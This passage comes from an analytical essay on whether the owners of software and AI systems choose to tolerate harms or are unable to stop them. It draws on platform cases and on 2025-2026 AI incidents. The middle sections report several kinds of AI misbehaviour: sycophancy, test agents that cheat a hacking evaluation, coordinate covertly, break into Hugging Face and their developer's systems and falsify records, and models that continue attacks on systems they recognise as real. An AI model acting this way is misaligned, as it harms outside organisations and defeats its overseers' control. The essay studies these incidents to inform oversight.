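Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the software on too few pictures of Black people and had asked too few employees to test it. More pictures should have reduced the errors, and Google says it did diversify its images. But at Google's scale, even a very low error rate produces many mistakes. If 500 million users, the figure Wired gave for 2018, each kept 100 photographs of people, one mistake per million photographs would still produce 50,000 offensive labels. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with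 the Photos team, supported removing the gorilla label because people rarely need to search for gorillas.

In 2015, Google could not meet the standard it needed, and it ended the harm by giving up a small part of the product. By 2023, it could probably have restored the labels but preferred not to, although nothing had visibly changed in the app. Google told The New York Times that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Its image-search tool, Google Lens, would not name a gorilla but returned pictures of other gorillas, which suggests that the software could recognise one. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision, also guessed that Google and Apple could by then tell apes from people but feared for their reputations if the feature failed again.

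### Fine control and the off-switch

In each of these cases the owner had trouble changing one behaviour while keeping the rest of the system as it was.

| Case | Owner's loss | How long it lasted | What failed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | More than $460 million | About 45 minutes | Position limit, monitoring screen, removal of the new code | Knight stopped sending orders; the SEC does not say how |
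| Facebook's ranking fault | Unknown, probably small | About five months, on and off | Demotion of repeat offenders | A bug fix |
| Hate speech on Facebook | Modest, even during the 2020 boycott | Removal share still low in 2021 | Automated deletion | Nothing, though Facebook reported half as much exposure |
| Data tracing at Facebook | Risk of fines of up to 4% of revenue | Nearly four years under GDPR by April 2022 | Limits on the purpose for which systems use data | Nothing by April 2022 |
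| Google Photos | Damage to its reputation | The block lasted at least eight years | Telling apes from people reliably enough | Removing the labels |

No owner in these cases tried to shut a system down and failed. The New York Times says companies in the industry commonly wall off a faulty feature instead of repairing it. It cites Microsoft's limits on its Bing chatbot in early 2023 as another example, but doesn't give a count of such cases.

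Google's Ask Photos, a search feature built on its Gemini model, is a more recent example. Google paused its rollout in June 2025 because of its speed and quality. A manager promised an improved version in about two weeks, according to PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy*. Nine months later, Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reported that users would get a simple switch back to the old search. Google evidently found it easier to let people turn the new search off than to make it good.

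The pattern is weaker evidence than it first appears, partly because it is close to true by definition. An owner who runs software on its own servers can nearly always stop the servers. A real test would need a case in which an owner decided to shut a system down and it kept running. Knight came closest, but its staff had no rule telling them when to disconnect.

Switching something off can also increase the harm, as it did when Knight's staff removed the new code. Facebook could have ended its faulty ranking in October 2021 by giving everyone a chronological feed, but the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues found that such a feed increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%. The ranking fault raised views of repeat offenders by at most 30%. These are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but a chronological feed would probably have reduced the time users spent on Facebook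 and shown them more misinformation than the bug did.

The cost of using an off-switch depends on how much else it shuts down. Google gave up a few animal names. To be sure that no personal data served a forbidden purpose, Facebook might have had to stop using most of that data for advertising, the core of its business. In the cost-and-loss model, when an owner loses fine control, the cost of control rises from the cost of a repair to the value of everything the off-switch would remove. Harms that would have been cheap to fix then become too costly to fix, and they persist even though the off-switch works.

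Crude controls also miss some of what they are meant to block. According to one user, in August 2026 Google Photos returned nothing for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana", even in the old search, although "hemp" brought up the pictures. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relied on that user's report alone, and Google had not yet replied. If the report is right, the block stopped people from finding their own photographs with those words but was easy to get round.

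### A handful of cases, mostly from one company

Three of these five cases come from Facebook, and all five became public by accident. The SEC published Knight's failure because Knight had broken a rule. Employees leaked the Facebook documents, and Alciné happened to complain in public. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in such a complex system, and asked how outsiders would know about one.

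Some of the missing cases are mentioned in passing. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test when trading began on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then limited the system to market hours and made it stop quoting after a trade, a kind of fine control it lacked in August 2012. The SEC mentioned the episode only to show that Knight had drawn too narrow a lesson from it.

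Google had a similar success with its Nest security camera. During internal testing the camera mistook some Black people for animals, and Google fixed the problem before customers could use the feature. The New York Times learned of this from one person who had worked there. The error was nearly the same as the one in Google Photos, but this time Google fixed it without removing anything users would notice. If Google has made many repairs like this one, owners lose fine control less often than it seems.

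Five cases are also too few to show that the off-switch is reliable. Even if all five owners could have shut their systems down, and the five were a random sample of serious failures, the result would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an off-switch that fails in up to 45% of cases. A switch that works 55% of the time will work five times in a row about one time in 20. The sample is also far from random, and it contains no system that did anything to avoid being stopped.

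## Incidents with chatbots and AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Chatbots and AI agents have also failed publicly, and in some cases the system worked around limits its developer had set, which no news feed has done. Four facts about each incident help show whether the owner chose to allow the behaviour or could not stop it: who was harmed, whether the owner wanted the behaviour to stop, how long it lasted, and which intervention ended it.

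### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company wanted a more intuitive personality, according to VentureBeat (2025), but users soon found the chatbot praising almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollback began on 28 April and took about a day.

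OpenAI trains a model by rewarding answers that do well on several signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Before release, the standard tests looked good and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement, and released the update because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns like the testers' block a release even when test results looked good.

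Facebook's 2018 ranking change went wrong in a similar way, because Facebook and OpenAI both rewarded a reaction they could measure and got more of whatever produced it. Users bore the harm, and OpenAI suffered only once the flattery became a public embarrassment. OpenAI could clearly control the behaviour, because it had kept the earlier version and could restore it.

OpenAI lost little by withdrawing a three-day-old update, so the quick rollback is weak evidence of how it would handle milder flattery that users enjoy and journalists don't notice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would also change its training and its standing instructions to the model, so it did not regard the rollback as a complete fix.

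### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in underwear or bikinis. Anyone could make the request in a public reply, so the results spread on X, which xAI then owned.

X first restricted the feature on 9 January 2026, when it limited image requests in replies to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and on 12 January the UK's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. That day X said it had stopped Grok's account on the platform from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for both paying and free users, and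 would block such images in places where they were illegal.

The feature harmed the people in the pictures while drawing attention and users to Grok. Musk accused the critics of looking for an excuse for censorship, which does not suggest that he was struggling to stop it. Grok produced such pictures on X for about three weeks, and reporters found that its separate app would still produce them afterwards. A technical limit can't explain why the company applied a filter by subscription status and then by country. The legal threat explains that sequence better, as it does Meta's plan to concentrate on scams where regulators were about to act. xAI tolerated most of this harm, though no filter would have caught every disguised request.

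### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into computer systems to learn what safeguards they need before release. In July 2026 it ran one such test, ExploitGym, on tens of thousands of agents. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unofficial message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

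The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent received a high reward for copying the program it was supposed to recreate. The attack did not raise the agents' scores, because they were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make.

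Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company's staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI earned nothing from any of this, so it clearly made a net loss. Once its leaders understood the behaviour, they wanted it to stop.

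OpenAI's technical report gives dates that show how long this understanding took.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | Nothing; nobody had noticed |
| Late May | Used the board and reached the internet | A staff team saw this, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know its significance |
| 26 June | Took administrator-level control of a shared internal service | Did not discover this until 5 July |
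| 27 June | Set off a security alert | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the same service until it failed | Found evidence of the takeover, took the service offline, revoked credentials and closed the known gaps |
| 7 July | | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to a research cluster | Investigated an alert, made the connection and stopped the test |
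| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the internal model that drove the attack |

The shutdown came about ten weeks after the first message and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI could have ended the test at any time. Its staff considered doing so in June but decided against it because they misjudged what they had found. That the behaviour lasted so long and hurt OpenAI is therefore not enough to show that the company couldn't stop it.

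OpenAI's off-switch did not end the attack on Hugging Face either. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs terminated on 12 July, but they could not establish why. Hugging Face had detected the agents and was closing the gaps they had used, but it could not switch them off. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents they were.

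When OpenAI did use the switch, it worked, though not all at once. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July they found one more copy still in light use. This was also an easy test. Some agents had learned to falsify parts of their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but the agents did this to fool the scorer. The result might have been different if they had used those skills, and their access to OpenAI's systems, to keep running.

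### Anthropic's disclosure and other cases

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of the six dated from April.

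An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Nolan (2026) described the models as having broken out of their environment, although by Anthropic's account no barrier had blocked their access to the internet.

The three organisations suffered most of the harm, and the two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, until the public registry's security system removed it. Anthropic did not want any of this to happen, and it stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began.

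The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then mistakenly concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped. Anthropic finds this cautiously encouraging but concedes that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

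Similar incidents happened when outsiders ran the tests. OpenAI has described one at Irregular, again with a misconfigured environment, and another at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, relaying the magazine Live Science, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agents took real actions without the institute's authorisation in 10 of 122 runs. It also reports that on 18 June, outside testing, an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending got into a government statistics portal and then three more government systems. Australian officials complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell them.

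### Two pauses and a shelved release

After the July intrusion, OpenAI paused work that let its most advanced models run code, then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the models it meant to release next. The second pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and the largest planned training runs stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in August that the stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

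On 20 September another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again and had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This time it cut the models off from the internet. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) says that Anthropic also halted training temporarily, but that summary is AI-generated.

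Both of OpenAI's pauses halted the activity, but the August measures did not prevent another escape about a month later. Cutting internet access resembles Google's removal of labels from its Photos app. In both cases the owner removed a function because it could not make the system use it safely. OpenAI was able to pause alone, for two weeks and then for 11 days, which is some evidence against the argument that competition leaves no developer free to stop. It is much less clear whether OpenAI could pause for a year.

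At the end of September, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

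The delay was therefore fairly short, and OpenAI had other products to sell in the meantime. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes a cheaper model that OpenAI released in October with the protections it had built for Astra.

OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, but 17 months later it held back a model because of test results. It may have learned from the first case, as it had promised to, but its incentives also differed. Users liked being flattered, at least at first, whereas a business that gives an agent access to its files and accounts loses money when the agent exceeds its instructions. The cost-and-loss model would predict both decisions even if OpenAI's attitude to safety had not changed.

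### Preventing, halting and knowing the risk

OpenAI called the July intrusion a "warning shot" about loss of control. The term "loss of control" does not distinguish between three questions whose answers vary from incident to incident: whether the developer could have prevented the behaviour, whether it could halt the system, and whether it knowingly ran a risk beforehand.

| Incident | Could the developer prevent it? | Could it halt the system? | Did it knowingly run a risk? |
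|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes, by holding back the update | Yes, within days | Partly; testers had raised doubts |
| Grok's images | Largely, by refusing such requests | Yes | Yes, once the first reports appeared |
| Attack on Hugging Face | The attempts, not reliably; the break-in, probably | Yes, once staff understood what was happening | Yes, though leaders did not know everything staff had seen |
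| Anthropic's three incidents | Yes, by checking the connection | Yes, on the day it found the first evidence | It ran the tests without its usual safeguards but did not know the connection was open |
| OpenAI's September escape | Not reliably | Yes | Yes; July had shown the danger |

Preventing the Hugging Face attack could have meant keeping the agents from trying to get out or keeping them from succeeding. OpenAI had no reliable way to keep them from trying, and the same kind of behaviour returned in September, after the company had stepped up its training against it. OpenAI has also described another model that often kept trying when it met a barrier, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox (the sealed-off computer it worked in). Earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. Developers want agents to be persistent, so they can't simply train persistence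 away.

OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses with ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in the same test. But if 700 agents attack without those protections, a hundredfold reduction still leaves about seven, and one agent was enough to start the message board. This estimate is rough because the agents influenced one another, so the real reduction could be larger or smaller.

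OpenAI had more control over whether the agents succeeded. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The version it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

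OpenAI's reason for lowering its safeguards applies to only some of them. A test of hacking ability has to remove a model's refusals, because a model that refuses to attack can't show how well it attacks. Monitoring the agents' reasoning as they worked, however, would not have distorted the results. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

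OpenAI had also received specific warnings. By 5 July its incident responders knew that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and two days later the company resumed the tests. It had closed the gaps it knew about and thought that was enough. Waiting until the monitors were running would have delayed a research test by perhaps a few weeks, and OpenAI showed in August that it could accept such a delay. The July intrusion was therefore partly beyond OpenAI's control, because the company had no reliable way to stop its agents from trying to get out, and partly tolerated, because it chose to run them without precautions it could have taken.

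The objection that this judgment depends on hindsight has some force for July but much less for later incidents. A defender of OpenAI could argue that the staff who saw the message board in May did not know how far agents would go with it, and that the people who resumed the tests in July did not know its significance. But on 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the higher of two levels of hacking ability in its safety rules. At that level, the rules call for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After that classification, nobody with authority at the company could be surprised that such a model might break out.

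### Who is telling the story

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the developers. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update "relatively thin" (Willison, 2025). He compared the fuller explanation, published a few days later, to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI wrote both explanations and had also made the decision to release the update.

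The outside review of the Hugging Face attack also had limits. OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of what its staff saw in May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the researchers say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They also say they were conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

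OpenAI's admissions about May and June are still fairly believable because they make the company look worse. Its claim that monitoring would have caught the attack deserves more caution, since it supports the view that the problem has a ready solution. Anthropic's judgment that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models also suits the company. Anthropic was in talks with METR about an outside review. METR has since asked for deeper access in future investigations, including staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved, The Decoder reports.

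Other evidence may come from investigators the developers don't choose. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. These could eventually show who weighed the risk of resuming the tests and what they decided. In October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, but the public knew the details of only a handful of cases.

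## How misreading the record distorts forecasts about AI agents

AI agents are too new to have a long record, so forecasts of how well owners will control them rely on the records of feeds, advertising systems and chatbots. The simplest method is to calculate how often owners stopped a harm and assume the same rate for agents, but the result depends heavily on which harms are counted.

### One record, three estimates

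Suppose a forecaster has collected 20 harmful behaviours (all numbers here are invented). Owners ended 4, and 16 lasted. Of those 16, 12 earned the owner money and 4 cost the owner money.

A forecaster who assumes that owners couldn't stop any harm that lasted will conclude that they lacked control in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%. But the 12 profitable harms would have lasted whether or not anyone could stop them. Excluding those leaves 8 harms, all of which hurt the owner. Owners ended 4 of these, so the estimate falls to 50%.

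At most 50% of the eight harms, the four that lasted, could have been beyond their owners' control. The share could be lower, because in the cost-and-loss model an owner also leaves a costly harm alone when stopping it would cost more than it saved. If internal documents showed that this was the reason in three of the four lasting cases, owners would have been unable to act in only one case out of eight, or about 13%. Without such documents, the share could be anything from zero to a half. The sample is also small, so even if all four lasting harms were uncontrollable and the eight were a random sample of costly harms, the usual 95% confidence range for the true share would run from about 16% to 84%.

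The eight cases are poor evidence about the 12 profitable harms, because nobody had much reason to try the available controls on those 12. Owners seldom pay to learn how to stop something that earns them money, so the remedies for profitable harms may be less developed. A forecaster who wants one figure for all 20 has to assume that profitable harms are about as hard to stop as costly ones, and should state that assumption.

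The 80% is still useful for forecasting new harms that appear under the same incentives, which will probably persist about as often as the previous ones did. It is misleading when conditions change, for instance when a new law makes companies liable, or when the harmful system is an agent that damages its owner's business.

The error also grows when a forecast depends on several events in a row. Suppose a company will keep control of its agents only if it can end three serious, unrelated failures, all of which it badly wants to end. If owners are unable to act 80% of the time, the company has a 0.8% chance of ending all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they are unable to act 50% of the time, the chance is 12.5%, and at 13% it is about 67%. The same 20 cases can therefore support a forecast of near-certain loss of control or one of probable success.

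### Where each mistake leads

People who mistake an owner's choice to tolerate a harm for an inability to stop it will think the technology is harder to control than it is, and will choose the wrong remedy. Suppose a government believes that scam advertising persists because filters are weak, and pays for research into better ones. The research lowers c, the cost of control. But when L, the owner's net loss, is negative, the owner profits from the ads and wouldn't use even a free filter. Better filters will then achieve little until a fine or a refund rule makes the ads cost the owner more than they bring in.

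This mistake can also distort the debate about agents, because people who believe that companies have failed to control a simple feed may decide that controlling an agent is hopeless and stop asking for measures that would work. Meta's income from scam advertisements is not a good reason to support a halt in AI development, though there may be other good reasons.

Forecasters who mistake an owner's inability to prevent harm for a choice not to will be too confident that fines or goodwill will be enough. Suppose a developer earns 200 a year from an agent that sometimes breaks into other people's computers. The break-ins cost the developer 5 a year, and it can prevent them only by switching the agent off. A regulator who assumes that the developer isn't trying imposes a fine of 50 a year. The developer pays, because 55 is less than 200, and the break-ins continue. The regulator may then conclude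 that the fine was too small. Only a fine above 195 would end the break-ins, by making the developer shut the agent down, if it can.

Even a sincere promise to fix such a behaviour doesn't give a company the means to do so. Heavy fines for something a company cannot prevent may make matters worse by giving it a reason to stop looking for incidents or to keep quiet about them.

For powerful agents, the more dangerous error may be to assume that owners are tolerating harms they actually can't stop. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that seek power over people in ways nobody intended. A bridge collapse does limited damage, he points out, but an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory spreads and becomes harder to contain. He thinks capable, power-seeking agents are more like the virus, which leaves much less room for learning by trial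 and error. That is a good reason to take more precautions at any given probability, but not to raise the probability itself, because readers can't tell how much of an inflated figure is evidence and how much is caution.

### How a tolerated harm can become one the owner cannot stop

An owner who could have acted in one year may not be able to a few years later. So even if most lasting platform harms were choices, it doesn't follow that owners could always have acted, or that the same will be true of agents. In this illustration, each year the cost of control doubles while the owner's net loss rises by 2.

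| Year | Cost of control (c) | Owner's net loss (L) | Fine needed to make acting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | More than 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | More than 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | More than 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | More than 10 |

Every year, the remedy costs more than the owner loses to the harm, so an owner who compares the two each January never acts. Yet the remedy cost only 1 at the start, and by year 5 the owner is losing 6 a year. A regulator could have changed the owner's mind with a fine of just over 2 in the second or third year. If both trends continued to year 10, the remedy would cost 512, the yearly loss would be 16, and the fine would have to be almost 500.

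The example assumes that the owner looks only one year ahead. If a single payment ended the harm for good, an owner who added up all five years would see that the harm costs 10 in total, and would pay 1 or 2 early on to end it. But the owner would have to know that the loss was going to rise. Suppose that in year 1 the owner thinks L will either rise as in the table or stay at −2, in which case the harm earns 10 over five years. Paying 1 now is then worthwhile only if the chance of a rise is above 55%. An owner who thinks the harm will probably stay profitable has no financial reason to stop it, and that belief may be reasonable given the evidence available.

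The sociologist David Collingridge described this difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once they do, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*. His example was the car, which was easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, control becomes harder partly because, by the time the risks are clear, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it and obstruct control.

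For AI, Kulveit and colleagues describe what they call anticipatory disinvestment. When a firm expects machines to take over a task, it stops training people to do it, and workers stop learning it. The people who could take the work back become scarce even before the machines can fully do it. Companies may also use their profits to influence politics, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and so block fines that would raise L. The owner's willingness to act can therefore decline along with its ability. Users can also make it harder for an owner to act. When people protested at losing the "personality" of GPT-4, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called such changes "a whole new switching cost", according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher.

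The harm in the table starts out tolerated and becomes too costly to stop, but it never becomes strictly uncontrollable, because c is always finite. It would become uncontrollable if the last working control were lost, for instance because the only staff who understood it had left. Chin and colleagues likewise argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

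The cost of control can also fall. If c halved every year from 16 to 1 while L rose as before, the owner would act in year 4, when c was 2 and L was 4, and would have been sensible to wait. Google probably found it easier over time to tell apes from people in photographs, while Facebook found it harder to trace personal data as its systems mixed more of it together. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects to gradual disempowerment on the grounds that trends can stop, and the same objection applies to assuming that c doubles on schedule. Better monitoring software would lower c for AI agents and growing dependence on the agents would raise it, but nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

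### Would owners deploy agents they cannot trust?

Carlsmith takes seriously the view that people would not use AI systems that developers can't control. If developers couldn't stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, he expects that few people would buy the robots, so few cats would die. Safety failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

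He therefore worries less about agents that obviously misbehave than about agents that do useful work and misbehave only in circumstances that testing missed. People are strongly tempted to use such agents because they can bring profit or help cure a disease, and because a competitor may use them first. Some of the harm also falls on others, as with carbon emissions. Each decision may add only a little risk, but the risks accumulate. If 100 companies each deploy an agent with an independent 1% chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

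Carlsmith concedes that drug companies also compete to be first without abandoning safety altogether, probably because liability, regulation and the market set a minimum standard. Meta's scam advertising shows what can happen where that standard is low. So the finding that companies mostly chose to allow platform harms is little reason for optimism about agents. Kulveit and colleagues argue that where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. A perfectly obedient agent would pursue them for an owner who tolerates harm.

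Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main reply in a guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, and that companies, regulators and users can intervene at each of the many steps between a more capable model and its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish control from alignment, which means giving a system goals that match its owner's. They think control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The limits on an AI system, they say, should be external to it, so that the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

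OpenAI's July 2026 incident is mixed evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is available. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any deployment decision, so an approach that concentrates on deployment would have come too late. Carlsmith called this "unintentional deployment", in which a system gets out of a training environment and gains influence in the world although nobody released it. But OpenAI had left monitoring software unused, an external limit that might well have caught the agents. That gives some support to the view that control is available, and also shows that an owner may not use it.

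Kapoor and Narayanan also oppose acting on harms that have not yet appeared. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because it might help criminals. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Regulating early, while control was easy, could have prevented those uses. The table's first-year cost of 1 leaves out such losses, which nobody can estimate at the time.

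They would rather have governments invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Software for finding security flaws has long outperformed people, and anyone can obtain it, yet it has helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The argument is mostly about criminals who misuse AI, but a hospital with well-defended computers is also safer from a stray agent. They admit that governments have invested far too little in resilience so far, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Unlike fines or research into control, resilience helps whether the owner is unable or unwilling to stop the harm.

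### Who pays when an agent fails

An agent usually has two owners, meaning parties that can control it. The developer trains and can retrain it, while the business that uses it decides what it may do and can switch it off. How a failure affects these two owners is the best guide to whether it will last. The examples below are schematic.

| Failure | Who suffers most | Effect on the owners | Likely result |
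|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the files of the business using it | That business | The business loses work, and the developer loses a customer | Both want a quick repair |
| The agent sends strangers misleading sales messages that work | The strangers | The business earns money | It lasts until a law or lawsuit makes it expensive |
| The agent flatters users and keeps them talking | Users, slowly | The developer gains use, at least at first | It lasts until it becomes a scandal |
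| The agent breaks into another organisation's computers | That organisation | The developer pays if someone traces the agent | It depends on detection |

The market should therefore deal fairly well with agents that fail the people who pay for them. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model that exceeded its instructions fits this expectation. Harm to strangers is different, because they aren't customers and may never learn which company's agent was responsible. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reports their view that safety works very differently across industries, such as aviation and self-driving cars. After an airliner crashes, everyone knows which airline flew it and which company built it, but someone whose server was accessed by 40 agents from a dozen firms may not know whom to blame for the harm.

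Reporting rules could help trace the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that European law requires developers to report some incidents, but that the duty has important limitations. It illustrates the risk that cases go unreported with two incidents from 2026, one involving RubyGems, which distributes software, and the other an Australian government health portal.

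These differences will skew the record of agents as they skewed the record of platforms. Someone who later counts only the failures that lasted will again find that owners almost never managed to stop a harm, as in the 80% estimate.

### Estimating ability and willingness separately

A forecast can avoid both mistakes by splitting the question in two. For a given harm and date,

chance that the owner ends the harm = chance that the owner is able to × chance that the owner is willing, if able.

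An owner is "able" to end a harm if it could do so at a finite cost while keeping the system running. It is "willing" if it will pay that cost, which depends mostly on whether the cost is below L.

| Harm | Able | Willing, if able | Chance it ends | If a fine raises willingness to 95% | If research raises ability to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents send strangers misleading sales messages | 90% | 20% | 18% | 86% | 19% |
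| Agents try to break out of their test environments | 20% | 90% | 18% | 19% | 86% |

A forecaster who recorded only the 18% would treat the two harms alike and might recommend the same remedy for both. Separate estimates would show that a fine would nearly end the misleading messages but hardly affect the escape attempts, while research would do the reverse.

Forecasters need different evidence to estimate owners' ability to prevent harm and their willingness to do so. Reversals, court-ordered changes and failures that hurt the owner are evidence about ability. Evidence about willingness includes what the owner earns from the harm, who pays for the damage and what executives have refused to do.

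The forecast should also name the people with authority to order a change, since a safety team may be willing when its chief executive is not. It should state how large a reduction in harm counts as control, because an owner can often halve a harm that it could not end. It should separately estimate the owner's ability to shut down the whole system, which may remain even if the owner loses finer control.

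The date matters because the two probabilities affect each other over time. An owner who is unwilling to act this year may be less able to act next year. If each year of neglect removes a tenth of the owner's remaining chance of being able to act, a 90% chance falls to 59% after four years. A forecaster should estimate how c and L will change if nobody acts. For example, staff cuts or new software that depends on the agent would suggest that c is rising.

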